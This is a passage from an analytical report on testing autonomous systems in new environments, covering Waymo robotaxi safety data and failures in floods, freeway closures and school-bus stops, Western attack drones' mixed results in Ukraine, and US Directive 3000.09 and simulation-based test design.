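An independent analysis supports the overall result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicate reports and crashes too minor for a person to report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds that a person would probably report.

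Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only begun limited operation in 2024, it was 4% higher. The Austin sample was too small to show that the cars did worse there, but the local data also did not yet support applying the overall 68% reduction to Austin.

### How a new city gets lost in the total

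The five cities in the table account for all 271.3 million published miles, so the total includes none from Dallas or Houston, where Waymo had carried passengers since February. Waymo shows crash rates only for cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison, which leaves out new cities until they reach that mileage.

We would learn little about safety in the new cities by adding their data to the total. If Waymo entered a city, drove a million miles there and had five injury crashes, over seven times its usual rate, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89% of the miles, so the pooled rate mostly reflects those three cities.

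Robotaxis need a separate safety record in each new city, and building one for injury crashes doesn't take long. By the zero-failure bound, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show a rate below the overall human benchmark. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury, more than Waymo had driven in Atlanta.

Waymo reviews each software release against a set of safety criteria before using it without a driver. It then uses crash figures to check that review, but does not use the pooled figure to approve new cities. Waymo argues that good results in the old cities build confidence that the same process will produce similar results in new ones. This is reasonable up to a point, and similar crash rates in five cities support it. But Waymo also used the process to approve software that it later had to recall, mostly for behaviour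 that had not injured anyone and that crash rates were therefore very unlikely to reveal.

### Floods in Texas and Georgia

A Waymo car may have been involved in another flood-related incident in San Antonio about two weeks before the one on 20 April 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

Heavy rain was presumably not new to the system, and the car on 20 April detected the water before driving into it, so the fault was in the decision to drive in. A tester who checked only whether the cars could detect standing water would have passed all 3,791 recalled cars.

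Waymo first responded by keeping its cars off faster roads that might flood. This restriction works only if the company can predict the floods, and it lasted about a month. In May, a Waymo car stalled on North Avenue in Atlanta with water almost up to its headlights, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Another drove a newspaper reporter through flooded streets several times and then left her stranded. If those were slower streets, Waymo's restriction did not cover them.

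Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. It told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather, and that it may stop the service when flash floods are possible, even though its cars can drive in heavy rain. It was also working on more software safeguards, and it had updated the software by the time service resumed in San Antonio in September.

### A storm in a familiar city

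The next major flood came in San Francisco, where Waymo had far more experience. On 18 November 2026, 2.31 inches of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city usually gets in all of November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets. Waymo had watched the storm approach for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. It suspended service at about 11 a.m.

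Waymo had driven more than 82 million miles in the Bay Area, but probably very few of them with this much water on the streets. A developer can operate in a city for years without testing its vehicles in conditions that occur there once in a decade.

Reports of the storm don't make clear how well the cars recognised the danger. One stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in the lane with the least water, which suggests that its software had detected the flood, but the car blocked other traffic. Another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, perhaps by the water. A car carrying a passenger stopped at a flooded junction, and Waymo's remote staff needed half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

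If the software commanded the stop, that was an improvement on San Antonio, because a car stopped in shallow water is safer than one that drives into a torrent. But a car that stops in the middle of a junction can hold up an ambulance, and many cars may stop at once because they all run the same software. Waymo cars had also blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

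Five days later, Waymo closed its Bay Area service before more storms arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company's post: "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." Keeping the cars parked is a sound precaution, but the company made that decision based on the weather, and it doesn't show that the cars can handle a flood.

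### Closed lanes on the freeway

A car can also enter a new environment without leaving the city. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, noted that roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways, and Waymo's cars had trouble with both within a year.

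The first three rows of this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the notice for Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What they did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | passed ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks | reviewed together with the events of 19 April |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | the same | restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars deal with closures |
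| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | drove between cones into closed lanes | restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | entered an active closure | stopped freeway rides in every city |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures. In the Bay Area, according to the notice, the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Some of the cars there may therefore have detected the cones and driven in anyway, much as the car in San Antonio did with the water.

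The April changes did not prevent the May failures, in which the cars entered by a different route. The June software made broader changes that improved recognition of roadworks, gave them higher priority and slowed the car whenever it might be in a closed area. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and the next entry the authorities have cited came 19 weeks later.

The problem affected three cars in those 19 weeks, compared with at least 13 in the first six months, so the remedy may have reduced it without eliminating it. Confirming this would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they passed in each period. The safety page's comparison covers only surface streets, so it can't be used to check.

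The sixteen cars entered on only four days. Like repeated runs at one test site, seven entries in one day are closer to one failure than to seven, though each car is a separate danger to the road workers.

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The June software update had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The patrol vehicles were apparently not in one, so the update may not have applied.

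California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that its cars' entries into construction zones on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company also stopped freeway rides in states where the ban didn't apply, but continued testing there with specialists at the wheel.

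Waymo deserves credit for stopping freeway rides everywhere, but the lack of injuries is only weak evidence of safety. Even if all sixteen entries had been harmless and independent, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper bound).

### School buses and a software update

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the children are clear. Waymo cars began breaking this rule in September 2025. By early December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

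Waymo had been driving in Austin since 2024, so the city and its school buses were already familiar when the software changed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release on 20 August introduced a different way of predicting what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on.

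The timing may have made the fault harder to find. Few school buses run in the summer, so if Waymo tested the release mainly in July and August, its cars would have encountered few of them. When schools reopened, the environment changed even though the streets were the same.

The fault affected all 3,067 recalled vehicles, wherever they drove. Much of the evidence comes from Austin, perhaps because buses there carry cameras that film passing cars. A city without such cameras might have had just as many violations without recording them.

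Waymo noticed the first event through its own monitoring and began installing a fix on 5 November, outside its normal release schedule. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter from the Austin school district complaining of five violations after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, since the update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

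On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

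This time, the car made the right decision, but a person overruled it. A developer that relies on remote staff therefore has to test how well those staff judge unfamiliar scenes, as well as how well the car drives. The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later and another on 25 March, which Talk1370 reported. Known violations seem to have become rarer after the update but did not stop.

None of the violations covered by the recall led to a collision. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, but the notice doesn't give the rates, so it is unclear whether the cars did better or worse than people.

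A rule requiring new tests only when a company entered a new city would have missed this fault. A software update can undo good performance in every city at once, including those where the developer has the most experience.

### Driving without a detailed map

All of Waymo's safety results come from urban roads it had already mapped, a limitation analysts have noted, according to Quartz (2026). Some developers rely much less on detailed maps. Wayve, a British company, trains a model to drive from what the car's sensors detect, so the company doesn't have to survey every street first. This could make entering a new city much faster, and it would make a car's first drive there a more direct test of how well the system transfers.

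Waymo's failures don't show that either approach is safer. A map made in advance would not have shown the flood, the cones or the bus's stop arm, so both kinds of car would have had to recognise them on the spot and respond correctly. A detailed map is useful after a failure, though, because the developer can quickly mark roads for its cars to avoid, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. A developer without such maps would need another way to keep its cars off those roads.

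Comparing the two approaches would require the same figures from both kinds of developer, such as interventions or crashes per mile in each new city before and after training on local data. Crash counts are of little use without mileage. IIHS identified 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving cars from Zoox, two other American robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a rate for either because only Waymo had published its mileage.

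### Snow in Denver

Waymo's cars will face snow in Denver, but the company's safety record includes very little driving in snow. Waymo prepared its software for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, according to Quartz (2026). It was still testing its cars in snow in November, two months after the service launched.

Some of the Denver cars are also a new model, the Ojai, which uses Waymo's sixth-generation system. The city, the weather and part of the fleet are therefore changing at once. If the crash rate rises in Denver, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

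Waymo could park its cars in heavy snow, as it did before the November storms in San Francisco. That would protect people, but it would also slightly bias the comparison with human drivers in Waymo's favor, because people still drive and crash in the snow. If 5% of human miles and 10% of human injury crashes occurred in storms, the human injury crash rate for the whole year would be about 6% higher than the rate on the days when Waymo operates.

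That bias is small compared with an 82% reduction. The bigger problem with parking the cars is that people who need a ride in bad weather can't use them, and crash rates don't measure this. San Antonio had no passenger service for five months after its flood. If Waymo published how many hours service was closed in each city, and why, outsiders could tell whether its cars drive well in snow or stay in the depot.

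## Drones taken from Western test ranges to Ukraine

An army often has to fly drones in bad conditions, whereas Waymo can park its cars before a storm. Since 2022, drones that American and European companies developed at home have had to work in Ukraine, where Russian forces make conditions worse by jamming radio links and satellite navigation, hiding their vehicles and putting out decoys.

The evidence is much weaker than for robotaxis. No agency requires drone makers to report failures, armies keep results secret, and most of the published figures come from companies that sell drones or from leaks.

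### What jamming does to different drones

Pilots fly many of the attack drones in Ukraine by watching live video. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone is lost, but the loss doesn't measure how well a machine can navigate or recognise a tank.

Other drones follow a planned route by satellite navigation, and jamming can leave them unable to determine their position. Some drones can navigate without satellites. The German company Helsing fits its HX-2 attack drone with a downward-facing camera and software that compares the ground with a stored map, according to Calibre Defence. With terminal guidance, a person picks a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. Target recognition software finds possible targets in the drone's video.

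No drone in Ukraine finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself, according to a study by the US-based Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Helsing told Odessa Journal that its HX-2 drone could technically do this, but that the company had not enabled it for Ukrainian forces. An operator has to choose the target and order the strike, and the drone can then finish its approach without a communications link.

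The version of the HX-2 that Ukraine uses needs its radio link until the operator has locked on to a target. This is relevant to Helsing's claim, quoted by Janes, that onboard AI makes the drone "immune" to electronic warfare.

### Anduril's Ghost and Altius

Early in the war, the American defence company Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones, which look like miniature helicopters. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites four people who said that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt planned flights. If the combination of the two caused the failures, testing the drone over hills and under jamming separately would not have revealed the problem.

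Reuters doesn't describe the tests the Ghost had passed at home. Anduril may have tested it under jamming that was too weak, or under none at all.

Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the start of the war. It said that its staff work beside users and update software in real time. It also said that an improved model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and proved that the company had dealt with the earlier problems. Anduril gave no figures in its reply comparing the Ghost X with the earlier model.

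A Ghost X spun out of control and crashed during a US Army exercise in Germany in early 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor fault, which it said it had fixed. An Army spokesman said the drone performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude, but needed better power management in extreme cold. Weather can therefore limit a drone even where nobody is jamming it.

Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can carry explosives, has a more contradictory record. Ukraine's security service stopped using it in 2024 because it lost contact with operators and missed targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril says its drones have destroyed many valuable Russian targets. Britain's Ministry of Defence told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later batch that Britain supplied for use in the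 Black Sea.

All these accounts could be true. The navy received its drones later, perhaps with newer software, and flying over open water differs from flying over land near Russian jammers. If so, results from one Ukrainian service are a poor guide to how the same drone would perform for another.

Two Altius drones also crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025. Anduril called such incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Two crashes would be much more alarming in 20 flights than in 500.

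### The HX-2 on the range and at the front

The HX-2 has the best set of figures from both test ranges and the war, though none comes from a full published test report. In October 2025, it hit its target in all 17 launches at the German army's Munster training area, according to leaked results described by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet. A rival drone, Stark's Virtus, missed twice. Video from another German range showed drones attacking a truck-sized target.

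Results reported from Ukraine were much worse, with only 25% of the HX-2s able to take off in a regiment's front-line tests. The figure comes from a November 2025 German defence ministry presentation, which Bloomberg obtained and Kyiv Post summarises. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the launch catapult. Three also said that interference near the front had cut operators' contact with Helsing's drones, according to UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues*.

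A Ukrainian document then recorded five hits in 14 cases for the HX-2, according to Militarnyi's summary of reporting by the German newspaper *WELT*. The document attributed most of the misses to unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls, rather than to Russian air defences.

| Place | Date | Reported result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, Germany | October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches | leak to the press |
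| Ukraine, front-line tests | by November 2025 | 25% could launch | German ministry presentation |
| Ukraine | reported in 2026 | 5 hits in 14 cases | Ukrainian document |
| Lithuania, US Army exercise | reported in June 2026 | 15 hits and 2 near-misses in 17 | trade press |
| Portugal | September–October 2026 | "100% strike rate" | Helsing |
| Meppen, Germany | November 2026 | passed, no numbers | German procurement agency |

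Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between Munster and the 14 cases in Ukraine. The combined 31 attacks included nine misses, all in Ukraine. There are 20,160,075 ways to choose which nine of the 31 miss, and all nine fall in Ukraine in only 2,002 of them. If the hit rate were the same in both places and the attacks were independent, the probability of a split this uneven would be about 1 in 10,000.

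The two Ukrainian figures must describe different things, because five hits in 14 attempts would require at least 36% of the drones to launch. If the 14 attempts include only drones that took off, and both figures are typical, about 9% of attempted launches would end in a hit (0.25 × 0.36). An army would then need about eleven drones per hit, compared with one based on the Munster result.

Helsing disputes much of this. It said it had not seen the presentation and rejected the claim of frequent launch failures. Germany's defence ministry said its leadership had not reviewed or approved the document. Helsing (2026) says that the drone passed its front-line tests, that Ukraine approved it for use and that the unit that tested it asked for over 1,000 more. But on the same day, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reported that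 the company had said it was too early to draw conclusions about performance at the front.

Soldiers' requests for a weapon are some evidence that it is useful, since they have seen it fly. But Germany pays for these drones, so the unit gives up little by asking for more. Whether soldiers use the drones they already have may be more informative. According to the German presentation, about 40% of the delivered HF-1s, Helsing's earlier model, were still in storage.

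Helsing also says the HX-2 scored at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Good results across such different landscapes and climates would normally be encouraging evidence of transfer, but the reported problems in Ukraine came from the catapult, the radio link and the controls. Testing over more kinds of countryside might not have revealed them. Testers needed to vary the jamming and have ordinary soldiers launch the drones under pressure.

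### From autumn 2025 to autumn 2026

The HX-2's later record seems better. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) reports that US soldiers in Lithuania hit their targets in 15 of 17 attacks. Realtid's *Daniel Eks drönare används skarpt i Ukraina* describes a Ukrainian state-media film in which a soldier says that the drone succeeds in most of its missions and that Helsing helps his brigade around the clock. Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026) cites an unnamed industry source as saying that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year.

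Analysts at Defense Express, a Ukrainian trade publication, treat these reports as a record of public claims because independent sources can't easily check them, according to 24 Kanal's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*. The claim of "thousands of missions" also leaves out how many ended in a hit.

Helsing told Janes that in the Portuguese trials the HX-2 attacked moving targets while satellite navigation was completely jammed all the way to the target. This tests the drone's autonomy more directly than the Munster score does. However, a 100% strike rate means little without the number of strikes.

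The HX-2 and the Virtus passed German live-fire trials in November 2026 (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The procurement agency did not disclose the number of launches or the success rate, according to UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*. The trials covered the final approach and the warhead, so they would not have tested for a faulty catapult or a link that fails 40 km from the target.

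Not all Western drones have struggled. 24 Kanal reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet attack drones in the summer of 2026, and it would be unlikely to use so many if they rarely worked.

### Which failures were failures of autonomy

Sorting the reported problems by cause leaves surprisingly few that the drones' own navigation or recognition clearly produced:

| Drone and problem | Reported cause | A failure of autonomy? |
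|---|---|---|
| Ghost: planned flights went wrong | terrain and jammed satellite navigation | probably, in navigation |
| Altius: lost contact and missed targets | Russian electronic warfare | unclear |
| Ghost X: crashed in Germany | rotor | no |
| HX-2: failed to launch | catapult | no |
| HX-2: lost contact with operators | interference | no |
| HX-2: missed 9 of 14 targets | video, target acquisition and controls | perhaps in part |

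According to the German presentation, the Helsing drones in Ukraine also lacked the AI components for mid-flight guidance, guidance on final approach and visual target acquisition. Helsing's January statement doesn't address this. If the presentation is right, the front-line tests were largely tests of a remotely piloted drone. They would then be poor evidence against Helsing's autonomy software, and any hits would not be evidence for it.

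A drone from the American company Shield AI flew near powerful jammers in a test and was unaffected, according to the company's co-founder Brandon Tseng (GovExec, 2024). American and NATO sceptics still insisted on a battlefield trial. Tseng says that this also succeeded, and a Ukrainian operator supported his account. The sceptics were right to ask for the trial, since testers control the jammers on a range.

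### Recognising targets in snow, trees and disguise

The strongest evidence for onboard software concerns terminal guidance. CSIS found that it raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so Ukrainian units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Terminal guidance works without a steady link or a very skilled pilot, both of which are often missing at the front.

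The study drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial. If better units received the guidance modules first, or used them on easier targets, that would explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it, because the gain is so large.

CSIS reports ranges for target recognition, not error rates. Software that once worked at about 300 metres now averages one kilometre in combat and reaches two kilometres under the best conditions. At 220 km/h, the HX-2's top speed, a drone covers 300 metres in five seconds and a kilometre in 16. The extra range gives an operator time to reject a wrong target if the link to the drone still works.

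The drop from two kilometres to one is also the closest thing to a public measurement of how much ordinary battlefield conditions reduce performance, but it doesn't separate the effects of fog and trees, or of summer and winter. No maker or army has published recognition rates by season, a serious gap in a country where the same field can be green, brown or white. Snow could also hurt navigation, because a drone that compares the ground with a stored map may not find the features it expects.

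The Decoder reports that developers aim for the software to spot decoys and camouflage that fool people, but gives no success rate. Army Recognition lists decoys, camouflage and weather among the HX-2's limits.

Decoys can make a recognition system less reliable even when its software hasn't changed. Suppose a system locks on to 90% of real tanks and 30% of decoys. If the enemy puts out one decoy for each tank, a quarter of the locks will be on decoys. With five decoys for each tank, 63% will be. A range test with a single real target can't measure this effect, because every target the drone finds is the right one.

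### Moving the tests to the front

Some American officials now acknowledge that the war exposed weaknesses that testing at home had missed, according to Espreso's *Ukraine forces U.S. to rethink approach to electronic warfare, drone systems* (2025). Part of the problem is access to test ranges. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial companies can't use ranges with conditions like those in the field.

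In July 2025, Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology group, opened a programme called Test in Ukraine to foreign makers of drones and other weapons. It received 45 applications within a month, according to Kohanets in *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones*. By 2026, dozens of companies were running tests, UNITED24 Media reports. Companies with a permit first test their products at a proving ground in near-combat conditions, and soldiers recommend changes. Some companies also receive battlefield data.

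A maker can send engineers or leave the work to Brave1, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies* (2025). Engineers on site can adjust a drone between flights, so a good result may show mainly that the company adapts quickly. Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the company only ships the drone, trains the soldiers online and waits for a report. Results obtained this way are a better measure of transfer and are closer to what a customer will experience.

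The main advantage of testing drones at the front, against a real enemy, is that developers can see how Russian jammers behave and how tired soldiers handle a touchscreen instead of having to guess.

But testers lose control of almost everything else. They may not know whether a drone missed because of jamming, wind, a bad battery or a moving target, and if the drone is lost, so are its onboard records. If drone A succeeds on a quiet day and drone B fails during a heavy attack, comparing the results doesn't show which drone is better. Flying a familiar Ukrainian drone on the same missions would help testers judge how hard the conditions were, just as LAGR used its baseline software to measure the difficulty of each course.

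Secrecy makes the published results look better than they should. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that in trials of a new type of small attack drone, "certain solutions" completed the whole cycle under various kinds of electronic warfare. It doesn't say how many designs failed, and it withholds technical details for security. This is sensible in wartime, but it means foreign buyers learn about the successes without knowing the failure rate.

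Front-line results also go out of date. If there were a 20% chance each month that Russian forces made a change that significantly affected a particular drone, a result would have only a 26% chance of still holding after six months (0.8⁶). A buyer should ask when the drone last passed a test and how long the maker took to recover from the last countermeasure. In July 2025, Helsing expected to finish qualifying the HX-2 for Ukraine within weeks, according to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, but the German presentation still described serious problems in November.

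### Half a million hours of one war

Developers can now train drone software on data from the war without sending a drone to Ukraine. Ukraine announced in March 2026 that it would give allies this access, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that the data include millions of labeled images. A Ukrainian official told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their code to a secure platform, which trains the model, but they can't copy the images.

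The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. No test range could produce as many examples of real vehicles under trees, and the footage should help with the seasons and types of camouflage for which nobody publishes results.

Even a large collection of drone footage can be unrepresentative. If most of it reached the ground by radio, it will contain few of the moments when jamming cut the link. Crews also fly where they expect to find something, and they are more likely to save and label a clear view of a tank than an empty hedge that the software misidentified as a tank. Collecting more footage in the same way wouldn't correct these biases.

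Once a developer has trained a model on images from the front, good results there would show only that the model works in this war, as of the date of the newest images. To learn how well it transfers, the developer would have to leave a region, a season or a type of vehicle out of the training data and test the model on it. Ukraine could offer this test on its platform without releasing any images, since it already controls which images the code can access.

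Buyers elsewhere will need that information. A German brigade in Lithuania is due to receive the HX-2 and the Virtus from 2027. Its likely enemy is also Russia, and the landscape is fairly similar to Ukraine's, so experience from this war should be useful there as long as Russian methods stay the same. Taiwan, which received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, has mountains, a warm, wet climate and a different opponent. The footage used to train a model in Ukraine will include many Russian vehicles in fields, but probably no Chinese landing craft.

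## What military and civilian rules require when the environment changes

Before an army takes a drone like the HX-2 from a German test range to Ukraine or Lithuania, somebody has to decide which earlier test results still apply and what to test again. American rules for autonomous weapons leave much of this decision to senior officials. Rules for driverless cars limit each approval to stated conditions, so a company has to request permission to operate outside them.

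### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023). It requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic environments and against enemies who adapt. Its definition of failure includes losses of function from jamming, false signals and decoys, so a maker can't dismiss a poor result by blaming the enemy.

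Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Apart from some defensive and non-lethal systems, such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in operations. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, expected countermeasures or intended environment fall outside the original approval. An unmodified weapon keeps its approval, but commanders must use it in ways consistent with how it was tested and approved.

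Much therefore depends on how officials word the first approval. Moving a weapon to a forest clearly falls outside an approval for "desert operations in daylight", but may not fall outside one for "ground operations". The directive says that the environment must "substantially differ" but doesn't specify by how much.

Those three officials would never review many of the machines in earlier sections. If an operator chooses each target, as with the HX-2 in Ukraine, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, so it still needs realistic tests but not the senior review. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles and aircraft, such as supply trucks, scout drones and buggies like RACER's. A two-ton buggy could still kill a soldier lying in long grass if it didn't recognise him.

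Scrutiny thus depends mainly on whether the machine picks its own targets, and much less on how unfamiliar its surroundings are. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing that policymakers should ask what happens when a system fails in a particular environment, as well as how autonomous it is, according to Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

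The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the directive's separate section on testing, so on a plain reading the tests are still required.

After a weapon enters service, any change to it must be tested to make sure that critical safety features haven't got worse. This check is narrower than testing whether the weapon still finds its targets. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests.

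Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, tests must also have shown that its developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. RACER's claim to retrain its software in a day would be useful evidence of this kind if it came with results from before and after retraining.

The directive doesn't specify how many runs or sites testing must include, or how many failures are permitted, so one official could take "sufficient confidence" to mean ten runs without a failure and another could take it to mean three hundred.

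### A revision that was due in September

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. On 16 September, Defense News still cited the 2023 version as current policy, so the Pentagon had apparently missed the deadline or not published the update.

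Much of the Pentagon's attention has since gone to creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the services' drone programmes together by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with target dates for nominating a commander, setting up careers in robotics and consulting Congress about new powers, but she mentions none for testing.

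The June memorandum's requirements for military AI include robustness, defined as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". An operational design domain (ODD), by contrast, limits safety claims to the intended conditions. Testing performance outside those conditions is difficult because nobody can list all the other conditions a system might meet. Testers could more easily check whether a system detects that it has left its intended conditions and then does something harmless, such as stopping.

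### Half the independent testers

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the armed services and judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office oversees test standards, approves test plans for major programmes and decides what extra testing a weapon needs after a change. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in its staff from 94 to 46 and an end to its contractor support. He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year.

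The staff cut left the directive's duties unchanged, so about half as many people now have to carry them out. Its effect on weapons is hard to measure, because a fault that a departed analyst would have caught will appear only when the weapon fails, and the report of that failure will probably be classified. The office's independence matters most after the first approval, when a programme's managers have little reason to ask whether a new environment calls for more tests.

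Congress may also move some of the testing to a new robotics command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal to create one with its own operational test authority. The command could test machines quickly with the units that will use them, but it would also be evaluating systems that it exists to promote. PerceptOR's organisers avoided this conflict of interest by hiring independent testers.

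### Using simulation to choose live tests

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems explains how test teams can meet requirements like those in the directive, but it is not binding. It warns that the performance of systems with learned components is unknown in untested situations, and that no single method produces enough evidence. It also recommends domain randomization.

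One chapter of the guidebook covers systems used for jobs their designers didn't plan. A past example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. An autonomous system has no crew to make such adjustments, so testers have to find out whether the new use works. A hypothetical example in the guidebook is a vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that then has to drive on the left in Britain, or on unmarked roads.

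The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. It suggests running the software through huge numbers of simulated scenarios, faster than real time. Even at 100 times real time, 10,000 computers would need almost two years to complete a trillion one-minute runs. Testers will usually have to sample the conditions, or use combination coverage to choose which ones to include.

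Simulation is most useful for deciding where to spend a small number of expensive live runs. It is tempting to spend them all on scenarios where the simulated system failed. That helps developers to fix known faults, but it can't reveal the places where the simulator is too optimistic. Suppose that the simulator predicts failure in 5% of scenarios, and that testers pick 20 live runs at random from those and 20 from the rest:

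| Simulator's prediction | Share of scenarios | Live runs | Live failures | Live failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 5% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Success | 95% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The estimated failure rate over all the scenarios is

0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.23.

The simulator alone gave a failure rate of 5%. An unweighted count of the live failures would give 48%, because half of the live runs came from the hardest scenarios. The 23% estimate is rough because there were so few live runs, and it applies to the new environment only if the simulated scenarios occur there about as often as in the sample. But the four unexpected failures show that the simulator missed something, and the testers would have found none of them if they had tested only where the simulator predicted failure.

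### Real vehicles and simulated enemies

Testers can also combine real and simulated elements in one run, which the guidebook calls live, virtual and constructive testing. For instance, a real vehicle can drive through a wood while a computer simulates an enemy. This tests the vehicle on real terrain, and the testers don't need permission to jam radio signals over a wide area.

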